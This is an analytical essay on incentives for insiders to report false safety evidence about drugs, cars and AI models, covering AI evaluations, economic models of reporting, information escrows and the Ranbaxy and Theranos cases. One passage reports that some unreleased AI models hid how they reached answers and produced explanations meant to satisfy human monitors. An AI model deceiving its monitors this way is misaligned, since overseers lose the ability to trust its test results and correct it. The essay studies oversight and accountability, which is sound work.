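# Whistleblowing incentives for insiders who know of false safety evidence

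## What counts as false safety evidence, and who is placed to report it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation by a current or former member to a person or body that may be able to act on it. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) proposed roughly this definition, and researchers still use it. The wrongdoing can be anything from theft to secret surveillance, but false safety evidence matters especially where products can kill. Companies that make medicines, cars or AI models have to persuade regulators, customers or the public that their products are acceptably safe, and sometimes they use false evidence to do so.

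Safety evidence means the test results, data and written claims that a company offers to show that something is safe. An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator with access to information the public lacks.

### Kinds of false evidence

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, separates fabrication (making up data or results) from falsification (manipulating materials or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research). Safety evidence needs more categories than these two, because a product test also has to resemble the way people will use the product, and the person who writes the summary is often not the person who ran the test. The examples below are invented.

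| Kind | Drug | Car part | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented results | A clinic enters blood-pressure readings for patients who never came in | A supplier certifies 500 brake hoses as pressure-tested after testing 40 | A developer reports a bioweapons evaluation for a model version on which nobody ran it |
| Altered data | A statistician moves two heart attacks from the drug group to the placebo group | An engineer changes a logged failure at 90,000 cycles to 190,000 | Staff change the score on harmful answers from "complied" to "refused" |
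| Omitted failures | A company submits four trials and leaves out a fifth that showed liver damage | A laboratory reports eleven wheel bearings that passed and drops the one that seized | A developer publishes refusal rates in English and leaves out the languages in which the model complied |
| Tests unlike use | A trial enrols healthy thirty-year-olds for a drug that people of eighty will take | A laboratory tests a door latch at room temperature for a market with Arctic winters | A developer tests a model in a chat window and sells it with internet access and tools |
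| Conclusions edited after review | A reviewer writes "possible link to stroke" and the summary reads "no safety concerns" | A test engineer writes "unsuitable above 120 km/h" and a manager deletes the limit | Evaluators write "we cannot rule out serious help with an attack" and the published text reads "low risk" |

Invented results and altered data are fabricated evidence: the document reports something that did not happen. Omitted failures, unrepresentative tests and edited conclusions are misleading evidence, since every number on file may be true while the reader comes away with a false belief. (The Office of Research Integrity draws its line elsewhere and treats an omission that distorts the record as falsification.)

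The table lists faults roughly from easiest to hardest to prove. A missing raw file is strong evidence that a test never took place, but someone who reports an unrepresentative test has to argue about what normal use looks like, and the company's engineers can dispute it. The order does not reflect harm, since omitting a failed result can kill as many people as inventing a pass.

### Safety evidence at an AI developer

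Safety evidence at an AI developer starts with evaluations, in which staff give a model prompts or tasks and score what it does, such as whether it helps with a weapon or tries to evade oversight. Developers then gather results into a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues aims that its developers did not intend). A risk report also draws a conclusion from the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a threat such as sabotage by the model, breaks the case for safety into numbered claims, and gives the support for each.

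Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these documents compulsory for large frontier developers (those that train the most capable general-purpose models). According to a summary of the law by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, these developers must publish a report on risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and control catastrophic risk.

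Because of that last duty, a developer's claim to have followed its framework is also important safety evidence. A developer could test a model faultlessly and still make this claim falsely, for example by saying that release depended on a safety review that took place afterwards. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that a release in breach of the company's own safety policy might not violate any existing law. METR now counts such a breach as an offence under SB 53, punishable by fines of up to one million dollars per violation.

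AI evaluations are also unusually easy to get wrong without changing any numbers. Anthropic wrote in a post of 13 November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or reorder the answer options. A model that handles a user's first message well may fail by the fifth, so a test made of single prompts can miss the failure. A team that wanted a good score would have many such choices that look defensible.

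### Who can see the fault

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, most of what outsiders learn about AI developers' practices is what the developers deliberately disclose, either by choice or because a rule requires it. Much of the testing takes place inside the companies, as Kumari noted in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A rival laboratory can test a brake hose by buying one and bursting it. It can also buy access to a released AI model, but it cannot rerun tests on an unreleased version or on one with the safeguards switched off.

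Gaps in a published document are little proof of concealment, because some are legitimate. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish evaluation information while taking care to limit hazards and protect commercially sensitive material. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers send details of their defences against rogue staff to regulators in confidence, since a malicious employee could exploit them. These reasons are sensible, but because of them an outsider who finds a result missing cannot tell whether the developer was being careful or hiding something. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds trade secrecy and copyright to the obstacles, and treats them as a reason to look to whistleblowers.

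Invited reviewers can check more than the public can, within limits. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a version that included five passages left out of the public one. METR could therefore judge whether those passages mattered, but it still depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence behind them.

Insiders see more of the evidence than outsiders do, but seldom all of it. For example, an evaluator who wrote "we cannot rule out serious help with an attack" would know what her runs showed, but might not know whether another team fixed the problem and ran the test again. The person who drafts the system card might get a table of results without the failed runs, and the executive who approves the release might read only a paragraph. Each of them could honestly say that they saw nothing conclusive.

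The main evidence on how much whistleblowers know comes from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The second figure probably doesn't show that insiders usually grasp the whole picture. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded, so someone who held a fragment and kept quiet, or reported it and got nowhere, would not appear. If anything, the figure is weak evidence that people with fragments rarely become successful whistleblowers.

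The people who write the documents are perhaps best placed to put fragments together. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. His public criticism was a general warning about haste and a lack of care, and he did not accuse the company of falsifying results.

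### Disagreement and deception

The Office of Research Integrity's definition of research misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) suggests that investigators distinguish error from misconduct by asking whether the methods follow accepted practice in the field and whether the fault recurs in the person's other work. It also suggests asking whether the person took reasonable steps to correct the record and, if there are many faults, whether most of them pushed the data towards the hypothesis.

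The guidance is not binding and covers only federally funded health research, but the same tests would work well for a crash test or an AI evaluation. However, they suit an investigator better than an insider. A university that opens an inquiry has to secure the relevant research records, while an engineer with doubts about one table cannot demand her colleagues' files and so has no way to check for a pattern.

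Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, did not make clear how much of the company's monitoring system had undergone red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat it. On 10 April Anthropic revised the passage to make clear that the red-teaming covered one key component and not the full system. An employee who noticed the problem on 8 April would have seen a safety claim broader than the test behind it, but could not have known whether that was intentional. The revision two days later would have mostly answered that question.

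Anthropic has made other corrections openly. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected a wrong statement about which public puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark it had used in training. In a later edition of the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered a score on a web-search benchmark from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. The guidance would lead an investigator to expect open corrections like these from honest error, and one of them was to the company's own disadvantage. But corrections take time to appear, so a worried employee who reasonably waits to see whether one comes may stay silent for weeks.

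Waiting may not settle a difference of opinion about safety evidence. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers seldom explain why their results indicate safety, and that they "underelicit", or fail to draw out everything a model can do and so underestimate it. Even if that is right, it would not follow that anyone lied, because competent evaluators disagree about how much elicitation is enough. An insider who thinks her employer stopped too early may be looking at deception, or she may have lost an argument. Deception would be more likely if there were evidence that she lost it for commercial reasons, such as a message asking the team to stop before the score rose further.

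Unlike a brake hose, an AI model may itself mislead the people testing it. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, published by IBTimes UK, relays a November 2026 report by the news site Axios that cited more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or produced explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The sources are unnamed and the account is second-hand. If the account is accurate, a test result can be false even when everyone involved acted honestly, and people become deceptive only if they learn of the problem and publish the result anyway.

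This kind of doubt does seem to keep people quiet. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence and the matter was serious. However, people who have already reported something have a reason to remember their evidence as strong.

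### The steps of the decision

Dozier and Miceli's 1985 model divides the decision to report wrongdoing into six stages, as summarised by Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024) in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*. A person becomes aware of wrongdoing, decides that it deserves action, accepts personal responsibility, thinks of at least one possible action, chooses among the options, and weighs benefits against costs. Fischer and colleagues reduce the six stages to four. They merge the first two because they argue that people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively.

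For false safety evidence, it looks like a mistake to treat noticing a fault and judging it as one step. Anyone can see at once that bribery is wrong, but it may take a month to work out whether a test set was unrepresentative. It makes more sense here to keep five steps: notice the fault, judge what it is, take responsibility for acting, choose a channel, and bear the result.

People do not go through these steps in order. Fischer and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects wrongdoing on ambiguous evidence, weighs the costs and benefits of reporting, and looks for more proof only if the balance seems favourable. In another example, a person who cannot think of any way to correct the wrongdoing goes back and decides that it was never their responsibility. The lack of a reporting channel can therefore matter early on, because an employee who knows of nowhere to take a concern may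 persuade herself that she doesn't have one.

Insiders can report internally (to a manager, hotline, compliance office or board) or externally (to a regulator, court, legislator or journalist). Some researchers use "whistleblowing" only for external reports that the person's job doesn't require. Near and Miceli also include internal reports and reports by auditors and others whose job is to object. This broader definition suits AI developers, where the person most likely to find a false result is an evaluator the company pays to look for problems.

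Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally and half externally, but more than 80% made their last report externally. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years. In these well-known cases, much of the time before the wrongdoing ended seems to have passed before the eventual whistleblower discovered it or after a first report failed.

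A reporter can also choose to report anonymously, so that the recipient does not know who she is, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but promises not to tell anyone. Neither hides her completely if only three people saw the failed test, because the content of the report identifies her. Only 13% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported anonymously, which the researchers attribute largely to their own reliance on famous cases.

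In Near and Miceli's account, the organisation then decides whether to stop the questionable activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it includes dismissal, demotion, legal threats and blacklisting. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it (the range reflects cases with missing information). Protection means rules that forbid retaliation or compensate for it, usually only for reports on certain subjects to certain recipients. A reward is money paid to the reporter if the authorities collect a penalty as a result of the report, and it is usually a share of that penalty. The programmes of the US securities and commodities regulators pay between 10% and 30%.

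## Models of the decision to report

An insider who has found a fault in the safety evidence, and who feels responsible for acting on it, still has to decide whether reporting is worth the cost. Economists usually treat this choice as a gamble. Engstrom (2014), in *Whither Whistleblowing*, describes whistleblowers as staking the personal and professional cost of a report against a possible payout. Many insiders also care about the people whom a dangerous product might hurt, so the simplest useful model needs a term for that too. An insider reports when

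qR + m > rL

Here q is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, and R is the reward the insider would then receive. The value she puts on preventing the harm, allowing for the chance that her report prevents nothing, is m. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is the loss she would suffer from it.

Suppose an engineer cares only about money, so m = 0. She puts the chance of retaliation at 60% and thinks it would cost her $1.5 million in lost earnings, so rL is $0.9 million. She also thinks a report has a 10% chance of leading to a $50 million penalty, of which she would receive 20%, or $10 million, so qR is $1 million. She reports because qR exceeds rL by $0.1 million.

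This margin is thin enough that she would stay silent if she put the chance of a sanction at 8% instead of 10%. Her reward is a percentage of the penalty, so it would be very small where the law caps fines at a low level.

The inequality also leaves out risk. If sanction and retaliation are independent, the engineer has a 54% chance of losing $1.5 million and receiving nothing, and only a 10% chance of any reward. If her savings and future earnings total $2 million and she values each doubling of her wealth equally (a standard way to model caution), reporting is about as bad for her as a certain loss of $0.88 million. If the reward takes five years to arrive and she discounts future money at 10% a year, its expected value falls to $0.62 million, and even an engineer who doesn't mind risk keeps quiet.

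So for most people, m probably has to provide much of the incentive to report, unless the penalty is enormous. The size of the reward also depends little on how much good a report does. *Whistle Blowing*, an analysis of the US False Claims Act, finds a gap between private and social incentives to report. The gap is probably wider for safety evidence. A company might pay a huge penalty if its false drug trial comes to light after patients have died, but a small one if an insider exposes it before launch, when the report would save the most lives.

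If the inequality is roughly right, adding a dollar to the expected reward should produce as many additional reports as taking a dollar off the expected cost of retaliation. Data would refute this if, for example, they showed that large rewards left the number of reports unchanged while better protection raised it.

### Why people wait

The inequality describes a single moment, but the engineer could also report next year. Suppose $0.6 million of her $1.5 million loss is company shares that vest (become fully hers) in twelve months, and she forfeits them if the company dismisses her before then. Once the shares have vested, retaliation can cost her only $0.9 million, and her expected loss drops to $0.54 million. Reporting would then be worth $0.46 million to her instead of $0.1 million. If she cares only about money, waiting looks sensible.

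A year later, however, the company has granted her another $0.6 million of unvested shares, so L has returned to its original value. She has also signed two more safety documents that she knew to be unsound. If reporting now exposes her to expected blame and legal costs of $0.3 million, it has a value of minus $0.2 million, so she stays silent, and each further unsound document she signs lowers that value.

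This trap depends on the engineer failing to foresee the new shares and the new signatures. An engineer who foresaw them would compare $0.1 million today with nothing later, and would report at once. But people may well make this mistake, because each delay looks short and each signature looks minor. *Whistle Blowing* points out that the main witnesses to fraud are often implicated in it, so the authorities often have to promise them immunity. In the example, immunity would bring the value of a late report back up to $0.1 million. But the engineer would then lose less by waiting, so the promise would work better with a deadline.

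The model predicts that reports cluster soon after shares vest or people leave, and that people who have signed false documents report less often than colleagues who only read them. If reports were no more frequent just after vesting dates than just before, that would be evidence against the model.

A more innocent reason to wait is that evidence takes time to collect. According to *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, employees often cannot meet a regulator's standard of proof until well after they see the wrongdoing, while a compliance department will act on less evidence. If the damage grows in the meantime, an employee who cares about it may report internally first.

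In Iwasaki's (2025) model, larger external rewards first raise the probability of an internal report and then lower it, eventually to zero. The probability may rise at first because a company takes an internal complaint more seriously when the next one might go to the authorities. It then falls because a large enough reward makes it worth keeping quiet at work while building a case for the regulator. The best reward therefore balances internal reports, which can prevent harm, against external ones, which deter it. Internal reporting has a strong appeal for safety evidence, because a company can rerun a bad test before anyone uses the product.

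### When several people know

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a further reason for silence, which he called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N people know about a fabricated test. If at least one of them reports it, everyone gains b, because the dangerous product stays off the market. Anyone who reports also loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would therefore report if no one else knew, but would prefer that someone else do it.

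Suppose each person stays silent with the same probability s. Someone who reports gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 of the others stay silent too, so her expected payoff is b(1 − s^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. This gives s^(N−1) = c/b, so s = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody reports is s^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

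| People who know | Chance that a given person reports (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody reports (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody reports (c/b = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 21% |

When c/b is 0.5, the second person accounts for more than half of the rise in the chance of complete silence as the group grows from one person to ten. When c/b is 0.25, the second and third people add equal amounts. In both cases the chance of silence approaches c/b as the group grows but never exceeds it. Lowering the cost of a report is more useful than keeping the group small. With ten people and c/b at 0.5, halving the cost cuts the chance of silence from 46% to 21%, while shrinking the group to three only cuts it to 35%.

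Nearly all the assumptions fail in real organisations. Colleagues talk to each other, and some have more to lose by reporting than others. If everyone knows that one of them is about to retire, they may all expect her to report, and she may do so. People also often don't know who else has seen the evidence, so an analyst may wrongly assume that her manager knows and stay silent.

This result depends on the assumption that c stays fixed as the group grows. If reports are anonymous, a manager who wants to punish the reporter has to guess who it was, and is less likely to be right with each additional suspect. Suppose the cost falls in inverse proportion to group size, so that c/b is 0.5 with two people and 0.1 with ten. The chance that nobody reports then drops from 25% to about 8%, which reverses the result. Anonymity could therefore matter more in a large team than in a small one.

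One report may also not be enough. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models potential victims of an abuser who faces a punishment much larger than his gain from the crime. In this model, each person is more willing to report when she expects others to report, the opposite of the volunteer's dilemma. The abuser also has a reason to limit the number of his victims, so a real victim can expect less support from others. As a result, reports carry very little information and crime is common.

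This result seems less worrying when colleagues all saw the same forged certificate, because each can be fairly confident that the others have something to report. It is more relevant to a company that falsifies one of twenty studies, each run by a separate team.

Researchers could test the volunteer's dilemma by comparing incidents known to different numbers of people. If incidents with ten witnesses were more likely to come to light than incidents with two, the simple version of the model would be wrong, at least where witnesses stood to lose about as much by reporting. But incidents that never came to light are hard to count.

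### Threats, and inspections without a report

The models so far treat r as a fixed number, but a manager chooses whether to retaliate and can often infer who reported from what the authorities do next. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this problem with an authority that can intervene, a wrongdoer who can credibly threaten to retaliate if it does, and a potential whistleblower whose messages the authority cannot verify.

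Suppose a regulator inspects a laboratory half the time after a report and never otherwise. The manager tells his only analyst that he will fire her if inspectors arrive. She keeps quiet, so no inspectors arrive and he never has to fire her.

If the regulator also inspects 20% of the time when nobody has reported, the manager must be prepared to fire a silent analyst in one year out of five to keep his threat credible. He would lose her skills and might face a lawsuit. He also learns less from an inspection. If he previously thought there was a 30% chance that she would report, an inspection would raise his estimate to only 52%, whereas under the old policy it would make him certain that she had.

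An authority whose actions depend too closely on reports can therefore end up receiving none. It could weaken this dependence by ignoring some reports or by sometimes acting without one. For safety evidence, acting without a report looks much better, because ignoring a true warning about brakes could kill people. Unprompted inspections can also find false evidence that no insider would have reported.

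An inspection can hide the fact that someone reported only if it looks the same whether or not there was a report. If inspectors go straight to the forged certificates, the manager knows that somebody told them where to look. Inspectors would need to ask for the complete test files every time.

In this model, a laboratory with no reports may be honest or may have frightened everyone into silence. A regulator could find out which by making unprompted inspections more frequent. If reports then increased, fear had probably been suppressing them. If reports never increased after such changes, even in places where inspectors later found falsified tests, something other than this kind of threat would be keeping people quiet.

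### Information escrows

Some people would join a complaint but will not start one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose a way to collect reports from them. They designed it mainly for sexual harassment at universities, and suggest whistleblowing as another use. Applied to a falsified test, it would work as follows:

1. An insider writes down what she saw and deposits the account, with any evidence, with a trusted third party called the escrow agent.
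2. The agent keeps it confidential until a second person deposits a report about the same matter.
3. The agent checks that the two reports match and sends both to the authorities at the same time.
4. Other witnesses who learn of the complaint can then add their own.

Someone who deposits a report with the agent keeps the right to go to the authorities alone at any point. She never knows whether her report is the first or the second, but she knows the agent won't release it unless another report matches it. The authorities also have more reason to believe two matching reports than one, because the second person could not have copied the first unless they colluded. The deposit is also a dated record, which helps if the case surfaces years later.

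Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow. They assumed that 5% of these direct complainants would use an escrow instead, along with 15% of the victims who would otherwise have made no initial complaint. The assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, so the pattern in the results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

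| Victims of the same person | Chance of an investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow | Deposits that never find a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

The same arithmetic applies to colleagues who know about one falsified test. If ten people know, the chance of an investigation would rise from 65% to 81%. If only one person knows, the chance would fall, because nobody else can supply the second report. An analyst who alone saw a failed result might deposit her account, feel that she had done her part, and wait for a match that cannot come. The agent could reduce this risk by asking her before the product's release whether she now wants to report alone.

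Escrows also do harm when too many people use them instead of reporting directly. In the simulation, the benefit disappears once somewhere between 25% and 30% of direct complainants switch to the escrow. It also disappears if 70% of victims would have complained directly without one. If the escrow requires three matching reports instead of two, 97% of deposited reports are never released.

Matching would probably be harder for safety evidence than for harassment, where depositors can name the same person. One insider may have noticed that raw files were missing, while another saw a manager change the summary. The agent would have to recognise that both were describing the same trial. Ayres and Unkovic expect many matches to be hard to judge even in harassment cases.

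Escrows can also conflict with rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it (a qui tam suit), but only the first to bring the claim qualifies. An insider who waits in an escrow could lose her place as first. Ayres and Unkovic think that some insiders would still prefer to act with others, because they lack the proof to win alone and because courts have allowed defendants to bring counterclaims against whistleblowers.

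Pooling reports can also make them almost uninformative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds that this can happen when the punishment is severe and a court adds up witnesses' accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence. An escrow avoids part of this problem if it matches reports about one specific test instead of collecting general complaints about a company.

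A trial of an escrow could settle much of this. The case for the escrow would fail if the trial showed that most depositors would otherwise have reported directly.

### How large a reward should be

In the basic inequality a larger reward always produces more reports, but some of the extra reports could be false. *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati, 2016) models this risk together with the personal cost of reporting. In the model, the best reward does not always rise with the personal cost, probably because a somewhat larger reward can make up for mild retaliation, but the sum needed to make up for ruinous retaliation would attract too many false reports. Givati also finds that when the risk of false reports is small, paying whistleblowers is better than employing police officers and investigators.

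His later article, *Of snitches and riches* (2018), adds that a larger reward may be needed when false reports are more likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a company that falsifies tests has a 30% chance of paying a $50 million penalty, and an honest company has none. Honesty then saves an average of $15 million. If false reports get honest companies fined 10% of the time, honesty saves only $10 million. A larger reward could restore the original incentive by raising the falsifying company's chance of a penalty to 40%, provided that it did not also bring in more false reports.

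Governments can also punish false reports. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino present a model in which severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher sanctions on fraudulent reports. The legal system must also be accurate enough that insiders don't risk punishment for true reports. Rewards should therefore work better for reports of fabricated evidence than for reports of misleading evidence, because it is harder to prove that evidence is misleading.

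An agency can receive too many reports, even if all of them are honest. Engstrom notes that an agency with a fixed budget must either ignore some tips or spend less on each. With 1,000 days of investigators' time, for example, it could spend 20 days on each of 50 tips but only two on each of 500. If two days are too few to tell a forged trial from a sloppy one, the agency will clear more guilty companies and pursue more innocent ones, so more whistleblowing could reduce deterrence.

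Engstrom suspects that rewards may be less effective in workplace safety than in any of the other areas where reformers regularly propose them. His analysis depends on how direct the harm is and how definite the legal rule is. Workers near a dangerous machine presumably already have enough reason to complain. False evidence about a drug or a car mostly endangers strangers, so a reward adds more to an insider's motive to report it. But the legal rule is likely to be less definite for misleading evidence than for fabricated evidence.

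The right policy also depends on why people report. Heyes and Kapur compare several psychological theories of motive in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2008). They find that the best policy generally neither imposes the largest possible penalties nor routinely pursues every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing. The basic inequality can capture part of this result. An insider may want to stop a dangerous product without bankrupting her colleagues' employer, in which case a ruinous penalty lowers m while raising R. If many insiders feel this way, reports motivated by conscience should become rarer as penalties grow.

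### Buying silence

A company can also change the inequality by paying the insider to keep quiet. Friebel and Guriev examined this problem in a 2012 article on whistleblowing and incentives in firms. In the worked example, reporting is worth $0.1 million to the engineer. The company faces a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty, or $5 million in expectation, so it could pay her several times what reporting is worth to her and still spend less than the expected penalty.

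If the reward is a share of the penalty and the insider cares only about money, she can never expect to gain more from reporting than the company expects to lose. The company can therefore always pay a single witness more to stay silent than she expects to receive for reporting.

Silence is more expensive to buy when there are more witnesses, although each witness can more easily leave the report to someone else. If ten people know and any of them might report, the company has to pay all ten. That costs $1 million in total at a 20% share. At a 30% share, each person's price rises to $0.6 million, and the total of $6 million exceeds the expected penalty.

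An insider who takes a single payment to stay quiet can still report afterwards, so the company would do better to spread the money over several years as bonuses or shares that she forfeits if she leaves. No manager needs to mention the falsified test, and an outsider would see an ordinary retention scheme.

If companies do this, employees who know about wrongdoing should hold more unvested pay than comparable colleagues who don't, and the difference should grow when the government raises whistleblower rewards. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence against the model than finding one would be for it, because senior employees tend to both earn more and know more.

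A company might also limit the number of potential witnesses by hiring fewer workers. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, argues that employers may refrain from hiring when rewards depend on the benefit of the report, but that rewards based on a worker's productivity remove this incentive. The effect could be perverse for safety evidence, because the people most likely to witness a falsified test are those who run tests. If De Mot is right, companies would be expected to hire fewer testers once their employees become eligible for large rewards.

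## Case histories of falsified safety data

Real insiders seldom face a choice as simple as the engineer's in the models. In the five cases below, companies falsified evidence about medicines, blood tests, cars, airbags and building insulation. At Ranbaxy and Theranos, employees complained internally and also reported anonymously to the authorities. At Daihatsu, a whistleblower told the company, which made the matter public the same month. At Takata, senior executives allegedly falsified evidence themselves, and it is unclear whether anyone below them objected. At Celotex, several people knew but nobody reported it, and the facts came out only after a fire killed 72 people.

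### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drugmaker and sold generic medicines (copies of brand-name drugs) in more than 150 countries. Dinesh Thakur joined the company in June 2003 to bring order to its research projects. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) is the fullest account of what he found. It draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and on interviews with employees and regulators.

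The World Health Organization inspected a laboratory that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs and found identical results for different patients. On 18 August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, who had become Ranbaxy's head of research two months earlier, showed Thakur the inspectors' letter. Another executive had just told Kumar that the problem went well beyond that laboratory. Kumar asked Thakur to check every drug in every market, and Thakur had his project managers compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators.

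After ten days of work, Kumar wrote a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had sold in Brazil since 2000. Elsewhere it had submitted data that were made up or came from other products and other countries. Company scientists told Thakur's team that managers had directed them to use brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in tests meant to show that the two behaved alike in the body. The team also heard that staff had forged and backdated a procedure document, then left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old.

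Almost all of this evidence was fabricated, but the fabrication was not always easy to spot. Kathy Spreen, a drug-industry veteran who joined Ranbaxy's US office in May 2004, noticed that the blood-concentration curve for one of the company's drugs matched the brand-name drug's curve perfectly, and at first thought the company must be very good.

Thakur told Eban that the fraud was common knowledge among senior managers. According to Thakur, one official admitted this to him, but that official disputes that managers knew and says they investigated because they did not. Kumar's email to Tempest fits Thakur's version better, because Kumar wrote that some of the problems had been apparent more than a year before and that he could find no documents showing an attempt to fix them.

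Fortune (2013) reported that Kumar presented the findings to a subcommittee of the board in late 2004. Nothing happened, according to The Hans India's summary of Eban's later book. When Thakur pressed the issue, the company accused him of downloading pornography on his office computer. He left in April 2005, The Quint reports, and in August he emailed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the World Health Organization and the US aid agency. He sent the first message on 15 August and hid his identity. After two weeks without action, he wrote directly to the head of the FDA, who responded at once.

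In the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), Thakur says the company knew about the problems and failed to correct them, which left him no choice. He also had a more personal reason to care. The year before the investigation, his small son had a high fever for three days while taking a Ranbaxy antibiotic, then recovered within a day on the brand-name version. One recovery doesn't prove that the drug was defective, but it probably made the harm to patients easier for him to imagine.

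The authorities took far longer to act than Thakur had. The FDA stopped imports of 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy factories in 2008, but Eban found evidence that misconduct continued well into 2009. In 2011 the agency let Ranbaxy keep the exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a drug that tens of millions of Americans take. The company pleaded guilty on 13 May 2013, almost seven years and nine months after Thakur's first message, and prosecutors charged no executives.

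Ranbaxy paid $500 million, of which $150 million was criminal and $350 million civil. Skadden (2013) splits the civil part into $231.8 million for the federal government and $118.2 million for the states. Thakur had filed a qui tam suit in 2007 and received about $48.6 million from the federal share, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. That is 21% of the federal share, which matches the percentage his lawyers at Stein Mitchell announced. They said the same percentage applied to the recoveries of participating states, so his total could have been up to $25 million higher.

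His lawyers also said that he had acted without expecting any gain. Lawyers would be expected to say this, but the dates support it. Thakur told the regulators everything in 2005 and did not sue until 2007. Only the first person to bring a claim qualifies for a reward, so reporting first and suing later would have been reckless for someone seeking money. In the terms of the basic inequality, *m* seems to have been large enough to produce his first report. It is harder to say whether he would have continued for another eight years without the prospect of a reward.

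### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that sold blood tests, claimed to have invented a better way to run them. Tyler Shultz, who worked there for about eight months, said that the company ignored failed quality-control checks and routinely discarded outlying values from its validation reports, which were meant to show that a test gives consistent answers. KQED relays his account, which first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*.

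This was mostly misleading evidence, and it was easier to defend than Ranbaxy's because scientists sometimes have good reasons to exclude an outlier. When Shultz first raised the practice with the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, she sent him to a vice-president, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. A junior employee could not easily have disproved this explanation.

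Shultz emailed his complaint to Holmes on 11 April 2014, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). Sunny Balwani, the company's president, replied by belittling his grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Shultz quit the day after sending the email, Dark Daily (2022) reports. In the same year, he wrote anonymously to New York officials who ran a testing programme that included Theranos, according to Longreads (2016).

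Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, had also complained to Balwani, who dismissed her concerns. According to Lubio, she then began to share data with Shultz. This informal exchange meant each could check that the other had seen the same faults, which is what an information escrow is meant to let strangers do. Both later spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose investigation appeared in 2015. WeMoral's *Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung were the Theranos whistleblowers* quotes Cheung describing going outside the company as "a final resort".

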